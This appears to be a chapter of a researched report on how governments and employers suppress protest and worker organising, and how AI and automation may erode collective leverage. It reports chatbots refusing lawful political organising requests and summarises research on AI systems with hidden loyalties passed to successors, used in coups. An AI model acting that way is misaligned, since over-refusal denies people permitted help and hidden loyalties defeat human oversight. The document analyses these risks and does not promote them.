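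The government maintains that its measures were targeted, proportionate and temporary. Western Standard's *Ottawa appeals Emergencies Act decision to Supreme Court of Canada* reports that a public inquiry agreed in 2023 that the situation met the high threshold for using the Act. The Supreme Court agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the government's appeal. It will also hear cross-appeals from two civil liberties groups, according to Juno News' *Supreme Court to hear Ottawa’s Emergencies Act appeal*. The earlier judgments stand until the court rules.

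Authorities in both Canada and China made an ordinary service depend on political conduct, as Mexico's ruling party had done with anti-poverty money. Canada did this openly, under a published order, against people whose blockades were already causing serious disruption. The Zhengzhou officials acted in secret against people who had mostly not yet arrived, and used public health as a pretext. Yet the Chinese officials faced punishment within days, while Canadian protesters waited almost two years for a first ruling. A ruling that late can still restrain future governments, but it comes too late to help the protest.

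Both operations were also small, partly because staff had to identify the targets. Software that matched camera footage or donation records with customer files could let an authority do the same to 100,000 people. Large numbers would then no longer protect participants, because a bank can freeze accounts far faster than the police can make arrests.

### Cutting off the network

An authority that cannot tell protesters from other people can cut off everyone's internet access. *KeepItOn Internet Shutdowns 2025*, by the digital-rights group Access Now, counted 289 shutdowns in 2023, 304 in 2024 and 313 across 52 countries in 2025. Media Rights Agenda's *AccessNow, #KeepItOn Coalition Releases Report on Devastating 2025 Internet shutdowns* notes that armed conflict, rather than protest, was the most common trigger for the third year running. The Wire, an Indian news site, describes conflict and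 protest together as the dominant triggers.

The totals also depend on what one counts. Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* lists only 69 total or partial shutdowns, in eight countries, between October 2025 and late October 2026. Ten were still in force at the end, including a block on Facebook, TikTok, YouTube and other services in Gabon, which had begun in February and was listed under protests. On 8 January 2026, Iran cut almost all internet access during widespread demonstrations. TechRadar's *Internet censorship hit 'half the world’s population' in 2025, Surfshark warns* (2026) reported that Iranians were still offline more than 90 hours later, and that the government was apparently also targeting Starlink satellite connections.

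The Internet Society, which campaigns for an open internet, writes that there is no evidence that shutdowns achieve their goals, but this doesn't show that they fail. Governments tend to cut the network when they expect a protest to grow, so protests might often grow after a shutdown even if it kept them smaller than they would otherwise have been.

An internet shutdown has disadvantages for the government. It stops card payments and deliveries as well as group chats, prevents officials from reading or flooding those chats, and alerts everyone in the city at once that something is happening. When an AI model refuses a request, shops stay open and only one user knows about it. We might therefore expect governments to replace shutdowns with more selective controls as these improve. Access Now's figures don't show this yet, as the number of shutdowns has risen every year since 2023. But many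 of these shutdowns took place in war zones, or in countries whose governments have little control over the AI systems people use.

### Limits that developers place on governments

Companies can also use deployment controls to hinder suppression. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that it had closed a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users had written sales pitches and corrected code for a surveillance tool. According to the users' documents, the tool searched Western social media for calls to join demonstrations about human rights in China and sent the results to the Chinese authorities. OpenAI said this broke its ban on using its models to monitor people's communications. However, the tool appeared to run on another company's open-weight model, so losing the accounts would have been an inconvenience at most.

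Anthropic has been in a dispute with a customer in its own government, the US Department of Defense, over the use of its model Claude. According to Anthropic's court petition, as described in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the department began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy. The petition states that the department insisted that September that Claude be available for "all lawful uses", and that Anthropic gave up all its restrictions except two.

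Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) names the two disputed uses of Claude as the mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The company argued that such surveillance violates fundamental rights and that current models are not reliable enough for such weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to give way in late February 2026, and in March the Department of War designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. This barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, but not in their work for other customers.

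Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the department had violated the company's right to free speech, and struck down the designation under one law. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld it under the other, by two votes to one. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks the contract allowed. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that these were irrelevant under the statute.

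Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree, since it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

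The government's argument has some merit. It is not obvious that a private supplier should be able to stop an elected government from doing something lawful, and a future supplier might impose limits that serve only its own interests. But surveillance laws may permit more than their drafters foresaw. A law written when analysts had to read each file themselves may set no limit on software that reads all of them, and a supplier's refusal can then be one of the few obstacles left.

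Anthropic's limit would only partly protect protesters. It covers mass surveillance of Americans, but does not clearly cover using Claude to study a few dozen organisers or to surveil people in other countries. Anthropic also said that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had not affected any government mission, so their practical effect is unknown. The department also had other suppliers. DW, the German broadcaster, notes that in 2025 the department had also commissioned OpenAI, Google and the company behind the Grok chatbot. One company's refusal can delay a surveillance project and draw attention to it, but can't prevent it if a competitor will do the work.

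### Whether safety limits get in organisers' way

Rules that stop officials from running fake citizen accounts could also stop real citizens from campaigning. A union that asks a chatbot for 50 versions of a message to its members looks a lot like someone preparing 50 fake accounts. In a hypothetical month, 10,000 users make such a request and 200 of them run fake accounts. If a filter catches 90 per cent of those 200 and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest, the company suspends 180 manipulators and 490 genuine campaigners. Facial recognition in a busy metro has the same problem, since most of its alerts may be false.

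The experiment by Liu and colleagues is a partial test with real models. The four American models refused none of the 288 requests set in a foreign democracy, half of which asked for help with organising. On this evidence, their safety training does not stop people in a country like the United States from getting help with a lawful petition or rally. The test counted only explicit refusals, so it would have missed vague or watered-down help.

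The same models were much less helpful with organising in China, which accounted for almost all their refusals. The published percentages imply that they refused about 45 per cent of such requests. They refused roughly two thirds of requests to organise against the Chinese government, but only about a quarter of requests to organise in its support. The developers may have wanted to protect users from a dangerous step, or the models may have picked up the pattern from their training data. Either way, the models gave the least help to people who already face the most obstacles. OpenAI and Anthropic also don't offer their chatbots in mainland China, so an organiser there would first have to get round that restriction.

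The two open-weight models were more restrictive at home and abroad. Their percentages imply that they refused between 36 and 44 per cent of requests for help with lawful political organising outside China, though they did not refuse requests about non-political organising at such rates. Both models are small and fairly old, so these results may not apply to newer ones. But people can run small models on their own computers, where no company keeps a record of the conversation, which makes them attractive to organisers who fear surveillance.

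All the political requests in this experiment concerned governments, so the results don't show how a chatbot responds to a warehouse worker who wants to contact her colleagues about forming a union, or whether the response changes if the chatbot belongs to her employer. Researchers could use the same method to test this, by writing pairs of requests that differ only in whether the worker wants to start a union or a football team and comparing how often each model helps.

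## Monitoring of workers who might organise

An employer can control more of a person's day than most governments do. A warehouse worker who asks a chatbot how to start a union may be using a chatbot and a phone that her employer provides, during a shift that its software assigned.

Algorithmic management means using software to do part of a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, drawing up rotas, setting pay and deciding whom to discipline or dismiss. Companies use it to cut costs or prevent theft, for example, but the records it uses can also show which workers talk to one another, complain, or miss a shift on the day of a strike.

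*Who's Got the Power?* (Frerick, Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026) uses the term "algorithmic unionbusting" for workplace technology that helps an employer identify, coerce or remove organisers. An employer can watch workers, keep them apart, send anti-union messages through apps they have to check, or use software to find and train replacements for strikers. All three authors work for American groups that campaign for tighter rules, and many of their cases come from press reports, so the cases are better evidence of what employers can do than of how common these practices are.

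### Scoring shops and people

In April 2020 Business Insider reported that Whole Foods, an American grocery chain owned by Amazon, was scoring its 510 shops on how likely their staff were to unionise. According to Computer Weekly, the scores appeared on a map, and the reporters had seen documents about it and spoken to at least five people who knew about it. The scores drew on more than two dozen measures, including staff turnover, "loyalty", racial diversity, calls to human resources and distance from a union office. Common Dreams (2020) noted that the map also tracked local unemployment and the share of families living in poverty.

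The map was "designed to identify stores at risk of unionization", according to a company statement quoted in Inverse's *Whole Foods Is Tracking Which Stores Are Most Likely to Unionize*. The company wanted to send more resources to those shops, though it did not specify what these were. The reports do not show that the scores were accurate, or that any union drive failed because of them. Most shops never have a union drive, so a manager who acts on a high score and then sees no union may credit the map with preventing a union that would not have formed anyway.

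Even a crude score could save an employer a lot of money. Frerick and colleagues report that UnityPoint, a hospital in Iowa, spent between $20,600 and $34,000 a day on anti-union consultants. At the lower rate, a month of consultants would cost about $315 million at 510 sites, but about $6 million at the ten sites with the highest scores. At that cost, a company could afford to act before workers had announced that they were organising.

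Frerick and colleagues describe files from 2021 in which IRI Consultants recorded hospital workers' personalities, finances, health, families and union activity, and rated how likely each person was to organise or vote for a union. Perceptyx, a software company, combines staff surveys with data on sales, productivity and ethnicity to predict which sites, teams and individuals are more likely to organise. Unlike a blacklist entry, such a prediction can count against someone who has never thought about joining a union.

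### Messages and shifts

According to 2021 reports, HelloFresh, a meal-kit company, tracked social media posts about its workers' union campaign and flagged them as spam. In 2022 The Intercept published leaked plans for an Amazon staff chat app that would automatically block messages containing words such as "union", "grievance" and "pay raise". Amazon was only considering this system, so the plans suggest what it might have wanted to prevent but don't show that it blocked any messages.

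Scheduling software could separate workers without interfering with their messages. For example, in a warehouse with 21 shifts a week where everyone works five, three friends on the same fixed rota would share all five. If the software assigned their shifts at random, any two of them would share about 1.2 shifts a week on average, and all three would work together only about once every three and a half weeks. They could still text one another, but they would have less chance to win over a colleague whose number they don't have.

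Frerick and colleagues list, as a known employer tactic, using scheduling software to move pro-union workers to other locations. But rotas also vary with customer demand, and a company that schedules only to match demand could isolate its workers from one another without meaning to. An outsider would need the software's settings, and probably the managers' emails, to tell whether the isolation was deliberate.

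### The union vote at Bessemer

The most detailed evidence comes from an Amazon warehouse in Bessemer, Alabama, where workers voted on joining a union in early 2021. *Weaponizing the Workplace* (Wiggin, 2025) examines Amazon's campaign against the union, using court documents from a freedom of information request and 42 interviews with workers.

Amazon sent workers anti-union messages through the devices that normally directed and disciplined them, as Boguslaw (2025) explains in an article on the study. It also used the devices to ask questions that workers believed were meant to reveal whether they supported the union. At meetings where managers argued against the union, staff scanned workers to check their efficiency and disciplinary records, which reminded everyone present how much the company knew about them. Boguslaw adds that algorithms rapidly changed quotas and rules. An employer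 could raise quotas to leave workers less time to talk, or lower them to remove a grievance until the vote is over.

The union lost by 1,798 votes to 738, according to *Crushing Unions, by Any Means Necessary*. The study is good evidence that Amazon used these devices, which it had built to run a warehouse, against the union, but much weaker evidence that they decided the result. The warehouse had opened during the pandemic, and *It'll Take a Movement* (2021) reports that few workers knew each other and that the union had to replace mass meetings with phone calls and Zoom. Workers there said Amazon used social distancing as an excuse to keep them further apart, though distancing also had a medical purpose.

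Later votes suggest that the technology was not decisive. In a second election at Bessemer in 2022, the initial count was much closer, at 993 to 875 against the union, with several hundred disputed ballots uncounted. That April, workers at an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island, New York, voted 2,654 to 2,131 for a union, although Amazon managed them with similar devices and quotas.

There is little broader evidence on the effects of monitoring. Frerick and colleagues cite surveys of union organisers which found that employers used electronic surveillance in 14 per cent of American union elections in 1999 and 32 per cent in 2021. These figures don't measure whether surveillance changed the results. Comparing the results of elections with and without surveillance would not settle this either, because employers have the most reason to monitor workers where the union is strong. The figures also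 leave out any campaign that monitoring stopped before a vote.

### Bonuses and deactivation

Couriers and ride-hailing drivers often have no manager to watch them, so platforms steer them with ratings, bonuses and access to work. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, describe a 2020 ruling by a court in Bologna about the delivery company Deliveroo. Deliveroo's system reduced riders' access to shifts if they failed to turn up for work, even when they were on strike. The system was presumably meant to discourage riders from booking shifts and not appearing, but it also penalised strikers without having to identify them as strikers. The ruling did not establish how many riders avoided striking to protect their access to shifts.

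A bonus can have a similar effect. Suppose a driver normally earns €100 on a Saturday and will receive an extra €80 if she completes 60 trips by Sunday night. If she needs Saturday's trips to reach 60, striking that day costs her €180 instead of €100. When each driver has a different target or deadline, organisers will struggle to find a day when striking is cheap for everyone.

Many ride-hailing apps also raise fares when drivers are scarce, which can discourage strikes even if nobody at the company has thought about them. If half the drivers strike and the higher fares would let the driver earn €150 that Saturday, joining the strike costs her €230. In the rule for joining, T now rises with k, the number of others taking part, whereas safety in numbers would make it fall.

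Research on bonuses has mostly examined harms other than their effect on organising. In Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), an appeal for new laws on platform work, some workers said bonuses and ratings had pushed them to accept unsafe orders. This suggests that incentives can outweigh a worker's judgement, but a strike also offers solidarity and the hope of better pay, so workers deciding whether to strike may respond differently.

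A platform can also deactivate a worker's account, which ends her income overnight. Others can easily miss this, and the worker may not know whether the reason was her organising, a customer's complaint or an error.

Workers have sometimes used these systems to their advantage. In 2019 the television station WJLA reported that Uber and Lyft drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, were raising fares by switching off their apps together for a minute or two before flights landed. The fare formula, which rewards strike-breakers during a long strike, benefited everyone who joined this short one. Waiting at the same airport probably made it easier for the drivers to trust one another. Couriers for DoorDash, an American delivery company, used a campaign called #DeclineNow to urge each other to reject badly paid orders so that the app would offer more. They needed many others to join,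 and anyone who accepted the low offers could undercut them.

### How insecure income and monitoring reinforce each other

Monitoring strengthens the threat of "the sack" that Kalecki described, because it makes an employer more likely to discover and punish an organiser. Insecurity makes the punishment worse, and the two effects multiply. Suppose losing her job would do 10 units of harm to a worker with savings and 40 to a worker without. If monitoring raises the chance of dismissal from 5 to 15 per cent, the expected harm rises from 0.5 to 1.5 for the first worker and from 2 to 6 for the second. The same software therefore deters the poorer worker four times as much.

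Monitoring can in turn make income less secure. NELP's *New Report Details Employers' Harmful Use of Digital Surveillance*, a statement by an American workers' rights group, links monitoring to unfair discipline, reduced job security and "a constant climate of fear". Frerick and colleagues point out that employers who record every small infraction can easily find a pretext to punish an organiser. Workers who know this may keep quiet even if their employer does not intend to do this.

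Low pay on platforms also leaves workers less time to organise. A survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, cited by Human Rights Watch, found that they worked 63 hours a week on average and earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. Workers in other countries told Human Rights Watch that they spent 30 to 50 per cent of their working hours waiting for orders without pay. Someone in this position may not be able to afford to lose a day's pay by striking, let alone to have their account deactivated. But many couriers share this hardship and can blame it on the same few companies, which also gives them a reason to act together.

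An employer that knows which workers are short of money can put pressure on them first. The files on hospital workers included details of their finances. Frerick and colleagues say a consultant could use these details to pick out people who would be easy to turn against a union, but they do not report that anyone did so.

### What the law allows

In the United States, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay and conditions, whether or not they have a union. As Frerick and colleagues explain, an employer breaks the law if it watches workers in unusual ways that tend to interfere with such activity, for example through binoculars. Even giving the impression of surveillance can be unlawful. But employers may generally continue monitoring that they began before workers started to organise, provided they do not redirect it at the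 organisers, so they have a reason to install extensive monitoring early.

Under the US National Labor Relations Act, a worker who believes her employer dismissed her for organising has to show that the employer knew about her organising and acted partly out of hostility to it. That is difficult if the official reason is a missed quota and she does not know what else the monitoring software recorded. The Act does not cover independent contractors, which is how ride-hailing companies usually classify their drivers.

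In October 2022 Jennifer Abruzzo, then general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), tried to strengthen these protections through a memo, which was not itself a rule. According to the NLRB, the memo said she would urge the board to presume a violation wherever an employer's monitoring and management practices, taken together, would tend to stop a reasonable employee from engaging in protected activity. Under her proposal, an employer whose business needs outweighed workers' rights would normally still have to disclose what technology it used and why.

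Her acting successor, William Cowen, withdrew it in February 2025. Mondaq's *Attention Employers* counts it among 31 memos he rescinded at once, and NLRB's *GC 25-05 Rescission of Certain General Counsel Memoranda* gives the board's backlog of cases as the reason. The withdrawal left the Act and earlier rulings unchanged, but it ended the attempt to extend them to newer technology. Unionised workers can sometimes negotiate limits themselves, though this doesn't help people who are still trying to form a union. In Equitable Growth's *How union contracts are protecting U.S. workers from automated management and surveillance* (2026), about 38 per cent of union members said their contract had at least one provision on the subject.

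European law is stricter for platforms. Article 7 of the European Union's Platform Work Directive (*Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2024) bars a platform's automated systems from processing personal data to predict whether someone will exercise rights such as joining a union or taking collective action. The systems also may not infer trade union membership, process data about private conversations between workers, or collect personal data while a person is off duty. These limits protect self-employed people as well as employees. The directive also bans dismissal by algorithm, and Simet and Bacciarelli note that it requires platforms to give workers a private channel they can use to organise.

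Article 7 of the EU's Platform Work Directive applies only to digital labour platforms, so it would not stop a supermarket chain from scoring its shops on how likely their workers are to unionise. Even a platform might argue that a score for a whole city, based on turnover and local unemployment, uses no personal data. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers other employers too, and a German regulator fined the clothing company H&M in 2020 for keeping records on its employees' private lives.

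Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, as 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (2026) reported. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had introduced parts of it. In late November, Human Rights Watch counted eight countries, including Germany, that had not published a draft. The European Commission can take late governments to court, and the court may fine them. Until national laws are in place, workers generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company.

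The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and workers all vote, adopted a treaty on platform work on 12 June 2026. The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions (Co-op News, *International Labour Conference adopts first convention on decent work*). According to Bot Populi, the governments that voted against were the United States and New Zealand, and those that abstained included the United Kingdom, India and Japan. Derechos Digitales (2026), a Latin American digital-rights group, describes platform workers' collective action as a key force behind the treaty.

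Convention No. 193 covers algorithmic management and protects platform workers' freedom of association, regardless of how a company classifies them. Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* points out that the convention will bind only countries that ratify it, and only once it enters into force. Like the European directive, the convention formally applies only to platforms, so warehouse workers with scanners would have to rely on other laws.

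## What happens when strikes and defections stop mattering

Even if people remain free to gather, automation could reduce their leverage, because employers and rulers would lose less from a strike or a refusal to obey. An employer that can run its warehouse without staff, for example, has little need to monitor its workers, because it can let them strike. Monitoring, distraction and censorship work differently, by making people less likely to gather.

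People can lose leverage without AI. In August 1981 about 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike illegally. The government kept planes flying with supervisors, military controllers and staff who had not joined the strike, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 of the strikers. They had organised well, but they had overestimated how much the country needed them that month.

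Suppose N workers strike, each does work worth v a day to the firm, and machines or other people can take over a share r of that work. The firm then loses

Nv(1 − r)

a day. If 5,000 workers each do work worth €200 a day and nobody can replace them, the firm loses €1 million a day. If meeting their demand would cost €30 million, a strike of more than 30 days costs the firm more than giving in. Once software can do 80 per cent of the work, the daily loss falls to €200,000 and the firm can hold out for 150 days. A union with enough money for 60 days would win in the first case and probably lose in the second.

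The formula assumes that the firm can do without the remaining 20 per cent for a while. If nothing can leave the warehouse until a person has checked it, a strike by the checkers still costs €1 million a day. The 1,000 checkers would have as much leverage as all 5,000 workers had before, and the other 4,000 workers would have none. The firm might find it cheaper to pay the checkers very well than to bargain with everybody. Partial automation can therefore shift leverage to a small group instead of removing it, and how long that lasts depends on which tasks machines learn last.

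Crowds won't necessarily shrink as soon as they lose leverage. But G in the rule for joining might fall over the years as people see repeated actions achieve nothing.

### The argument of *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply this reasoning to whole societies. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures at present serve people's interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees this.
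2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and boycotts, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI does more of the work, people lose the influence that came from being needed, and their deliberate acts carry less weight too.
4. Where these systems already reward things that harm people, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
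5. Problems spread from one system to another, for example when rich companies buy political influence.
6. If all the systems drift away from human interests together, people could lose control over resources and decisions, and in the worst case the means to stay alive.

Steps 2 and 3 matter most for mobilisation. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a state needs its citizens to pay taxes and to serve as police, soldiers and officials. It can't treat them too badly, because the security forces are drawn from the population and may refuse orders or let the government fall. A state that taxed AI companies and policed its streets with machines would be free of both constraints.

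They also claim that an AI-powered security apparatus "eliminates the possibility of meaningful protest or revolution", though elsewhere in the paper they say more cautiously that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might be able to predict unrest and shut it down. The claim combines two dangers. The first is that the state could pre-empt protests, for which the evidence from China is suggestive but limited. The second is that the state would no longer need the protesters' cooperation, which could happen even without surveillance.

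Strikes and defections could stop mattering without anyone planning it. Companies replace staff with AI because their competitors do, and governments invest in it to keep up with rival states. If nobody intends to weaken citizens, the result is not suppression. The change may also be hard to notice in time. In a simplified projection in the paper, inspired by simulations by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and then collapse before machines can do everything. In that case, workers would have the least to complain about while they still had leverage, and would lose it just as their grievances became serious.

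The argument is weakest in how much of people's present influence it attributes to their being needed. Kulveit and colleagues admit that this is hard to judge, because no society has ever run without human labour. The nearest comparison is with states funded mainly by oil.

### What oil states show

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource such as oil instead of from taxing its people. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, argue that AI could put governments and companies everywhere in this position. A government builds schools and roads partly because they help people produce more that it can tax. If nearly all its revenue came from AI, this reason for spending on people would disappear. They suggest watching where states get their revenue. Corporate taxes brought in 11.5 per cent of the average OECD state's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about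 30 per cent of Norway's and 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, reproduce a formula by Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can raise by taxing labour, as a share of national income:

(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α)).

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly people cut back taxed work when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5 and workers receive 60 per cent of national income, the maximum is about 46 per cent. If workers receive only 20 per cent, the maximum falls to about 18 per cent, and the government has to raise most of its money from other sources.

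Political scientists disagree about whether oil income harms democracy. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ross suggested that oil money lets a government keep taxes low, spend generously and pay for stronger security forces. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) objected that oil countries may have differed from others before anyone found oil there. Haber and Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, some back to the nineteenth century, and found that a country generally did not become less democratic as its resource income rose.

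Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied in *The Big Oil Change*, using Haber and Menaldo's data, that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s. Before that, foreign companies kept much of the profit, but many governments then nationalised their oil industries. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil money does the most political harm when it goes straight to rulers. AI profits go first to private companies, so the comparison with oil would fit best where a government owns those companies or depends on taxing them.

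Oil states have differed widely in how they treat their people. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes research by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog on Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the early 1970s, and both later received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 children in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109 per 1,000 births, while the president's circle kept the oil money.

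Eibl and Hertog attribute such differences to how much rulers feared being overthrown. Oman's sultan faced an armed rebellion in the province of Dhofar until the mid-1970s and spent heavily on public services. Omanis therefore had leverage even though the state hardly needed their taxes. Drago and Laine do not think the possibility of revolt would protect people from a government with advanced AI, because such a government could detect nearly every threat and use cheap autonomous drones against an uprising. Their argument so depends on machines replacing soldiers as well as taxpayers.

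### When soldiers refuse

Iran was an oil state too, but in late 1978 its oil workers went on strike and cut production from nearly 6 million barrels a day to well under half of that. On 11 February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, and the monarchy fell. The Shah's government had plenty of oil, but it still needed workers to pump it and soldiers to defend the regime.

In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) argue that mass movements often succeed through disruption and defections. They assembled data on 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government or free a territory, and reported that nonviolent campaigns had been more than twice as effective as violent ones (Harvard Gazette, *Why nonviolent resistance beats violent force in effecting social, political change*, 2019). They argue that peaceful campaigns attract more people, and that larger campaigns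 can cause more disruption and win over more of the ruler's supporters, including soldiers. According to Levine's summary of the book, also called *Why Civil Resistance Works*, 60 per cent of the larger nonviolent campaigns brought about defections by security forces.

Soldiers may defect partly because a campaign is already succeeding, since they have good reason to abandon a government they expect to lose. So it is hard to know how many successful campaigns would have failed if the soldiers had stayed loyal. But a ruler whose soldiers refuse to fire has few other ways to clear protesters from a square.

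Members of the security forces who resist orders usually do so in quieter ways than joining the rebels. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, found that nonviolent campaigns made members of the security forces more likely to shirk their duties, criticise the government or withdraw their support. Desertion and changing sides were more likely during violent campaigns. Automation would remove shirking more easily than other kinds of resistance. A police officer can search a street slowly or pretend not to recognise a neighbour, whereas a drone with a list of faces has no personal ties to the people it is searching for.

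Rulers have long tried to guard against their own forces, for example by setting up rival units that watch one another. But Dahl (2016), in *Military Defection*, found that defection was more likely where rulers had taken a broad set of such precautions. Governments like these can look very stable and still collapse quickly. A ruler who cannot trust his army might therefore be especially keen to replace part of it with machines.

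The main findings of Chenoweth and Stephan's book are now in dispute. *Civil resistance in the streetlight* (Dworschak 2023) reproduced them but warned that the data may leave out campaigns that attracted little attention. *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* (Crabtree and Holbein 2026) concluded that some results had been misreported, that others changed under reasonable alternative calculations, and that the data give no clear basis for saying that peaceful campaigns are much more effective than violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan published corrected tables in April 2026. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists a working paper of theirs from that August, apparently a reply, whose title calls the evidence "surprisingly strong". The dispute is mostly about how peaceful campaigns compare with violent ones. Soldiers' refusals could matter a great deal even if peaceful campaigns do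 no better.

Peaceful campaigns have also succeeded less often since 2001, according to Chenoweth and Shay's *Updating nonviolent campaigns*. Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy* cites Chenoweth's figures that fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent revolutions and 8 per cent of violent ones succeeded after 2010. The Ash Center's *Nonviolent Action Lab* reports that about 90 per cent of mass movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. The last two sources probably count different kinds of campaign.

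This decline began long before AI could replace soldiers or workers, so it should not be blamed on that replacement. Peace Science Digest lists other possible reasons, such as inexperienced organisers and more violence at the edges of peaceful movements. It also suggests that governments have become better at keeping their security forces loyal. If so, rulers have already found ways to prevent defections without replacing anybody, perhaps through better pay or closer supervision.

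### Seizing power with few people

Refusals also protect against coups. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but the elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this obstacle, because a small group could use it to do work that once required the cooperation of many people.

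They describe three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone at an AI company could build hidden loyalties into systems that the army or government later adopts, and these systems might pass the loyalties on when they help build their successors. Or a few people could get sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Unlike the process Kulveit and colleagues describe, all three require somebody who wants power, and they could be much faster.

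The paper concerns AI systems more capable than those that existed when it appeared, and it had no AI-enabled coup to study. Davidson and colleagues propose safeguards that might preserve the old protection. They want AI systems to refuse to help with coups, outside experts to check the systems for hidden loyalties, and several groups to have access to the most capable ones. A refusal built into a military system would serve the same purpose as the Alpha unit's refusal in 1991. But the developer or the government decides what a machine will refuse, whereas soldiers can decide for themselves when an order has gone too far. The dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense over "all lawful uses" was partly about whether the developer or the government should make that decision.

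### How much leverage people had in 2026

AI had replaced only a small part of human labour by 2026. Irwin and colleagues, who warn that automation could ruin public finances, accept that it is still unclear whether AI will cause mass unemployment. They cite research by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen on young workers in jobs where AI can do much of the work. *No Widespread Displacement*, an August 2026 update by the same economists, put employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI at 19 per cent below that of their peers. If employers are simply hiring fewer beginners, the loss of leverage is easy to miss, because the people affected never had a job from which to strike.

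Work with objects and people has been harder to automate than work at a screen, and Drago and Laine expect it to last longer because robots have improved more slowly than software. Workers in both kinds of job have used the leverage they still had to protect it. Tens of thousands of dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts went on strike in October 2024. Within three days they were offered a 62 per cent pay rise over six years, and they later won limits on automation in the ports. Hollywood's screenwriters, whose work AI can imitate more easily, had won limits on its use in 2023, but only after 148 days on strike.

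Governments still need people to police and fight. Chinese police departments hired fewer officers after buying facial recognition, but they did not stop hiring. In 2025, Moscow's police were reportedly still using metro cameras to find men for the army, which would be unnecessary if Russia could fight with machines alone.

Employees of AI companies are unusual because they are scarce and are building the systems that may replace other people. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. The threat worked because the company would have been worth little without them. But they were trying to restore their own boss, and many had shares whose value depended on the outcome, so the episode does not show that they would take the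 same risk for the public.

In July 2026, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". A letter can help create common knowledge among colleagues of how many of them agree, but it doesn't withhold any work. It is therefore weak evidence of leverage unless the employer believes the signatories would refuse to work or resign. Drago and Laine use Silicon Valley's staff, with their free meals and laundry, as an example of workers whom companies have to please, though they add in a footnote that this was true at least until AI became better at programming.

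### Votes, ownership and law

People who do no paid work can still have great influence. British pensioners cannot strike, but they vote in large numbers. Since 2011, with one partial suspension, governments of different parties have kept a rule that raises the state pension each year by the highest of wage growth, price growth or 2.5 per cent. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine accept that votes are a source of power separate from economic usefulness, and think that democracy is probably necessary for avoiding the curse. They cite research by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that countries that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, now has a public fund worth more than $300,000 for each inhabitant. Drago and Laine add that institutions and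 cultures also have inertia, although they expect economic incentives to win in the long run.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue while mattering less and less. A vote changes a government only if officials and soldiers accept the result, and it changes policy only if somebody carries out the new one. People now do both. If AI systems wrote the laws and ran the ministries, voters could still replace the politicians but might have little control over policy. Norway's oil wealth never replaced its officials, soldiers or most of its workers, so its example doesn't settle the matter.

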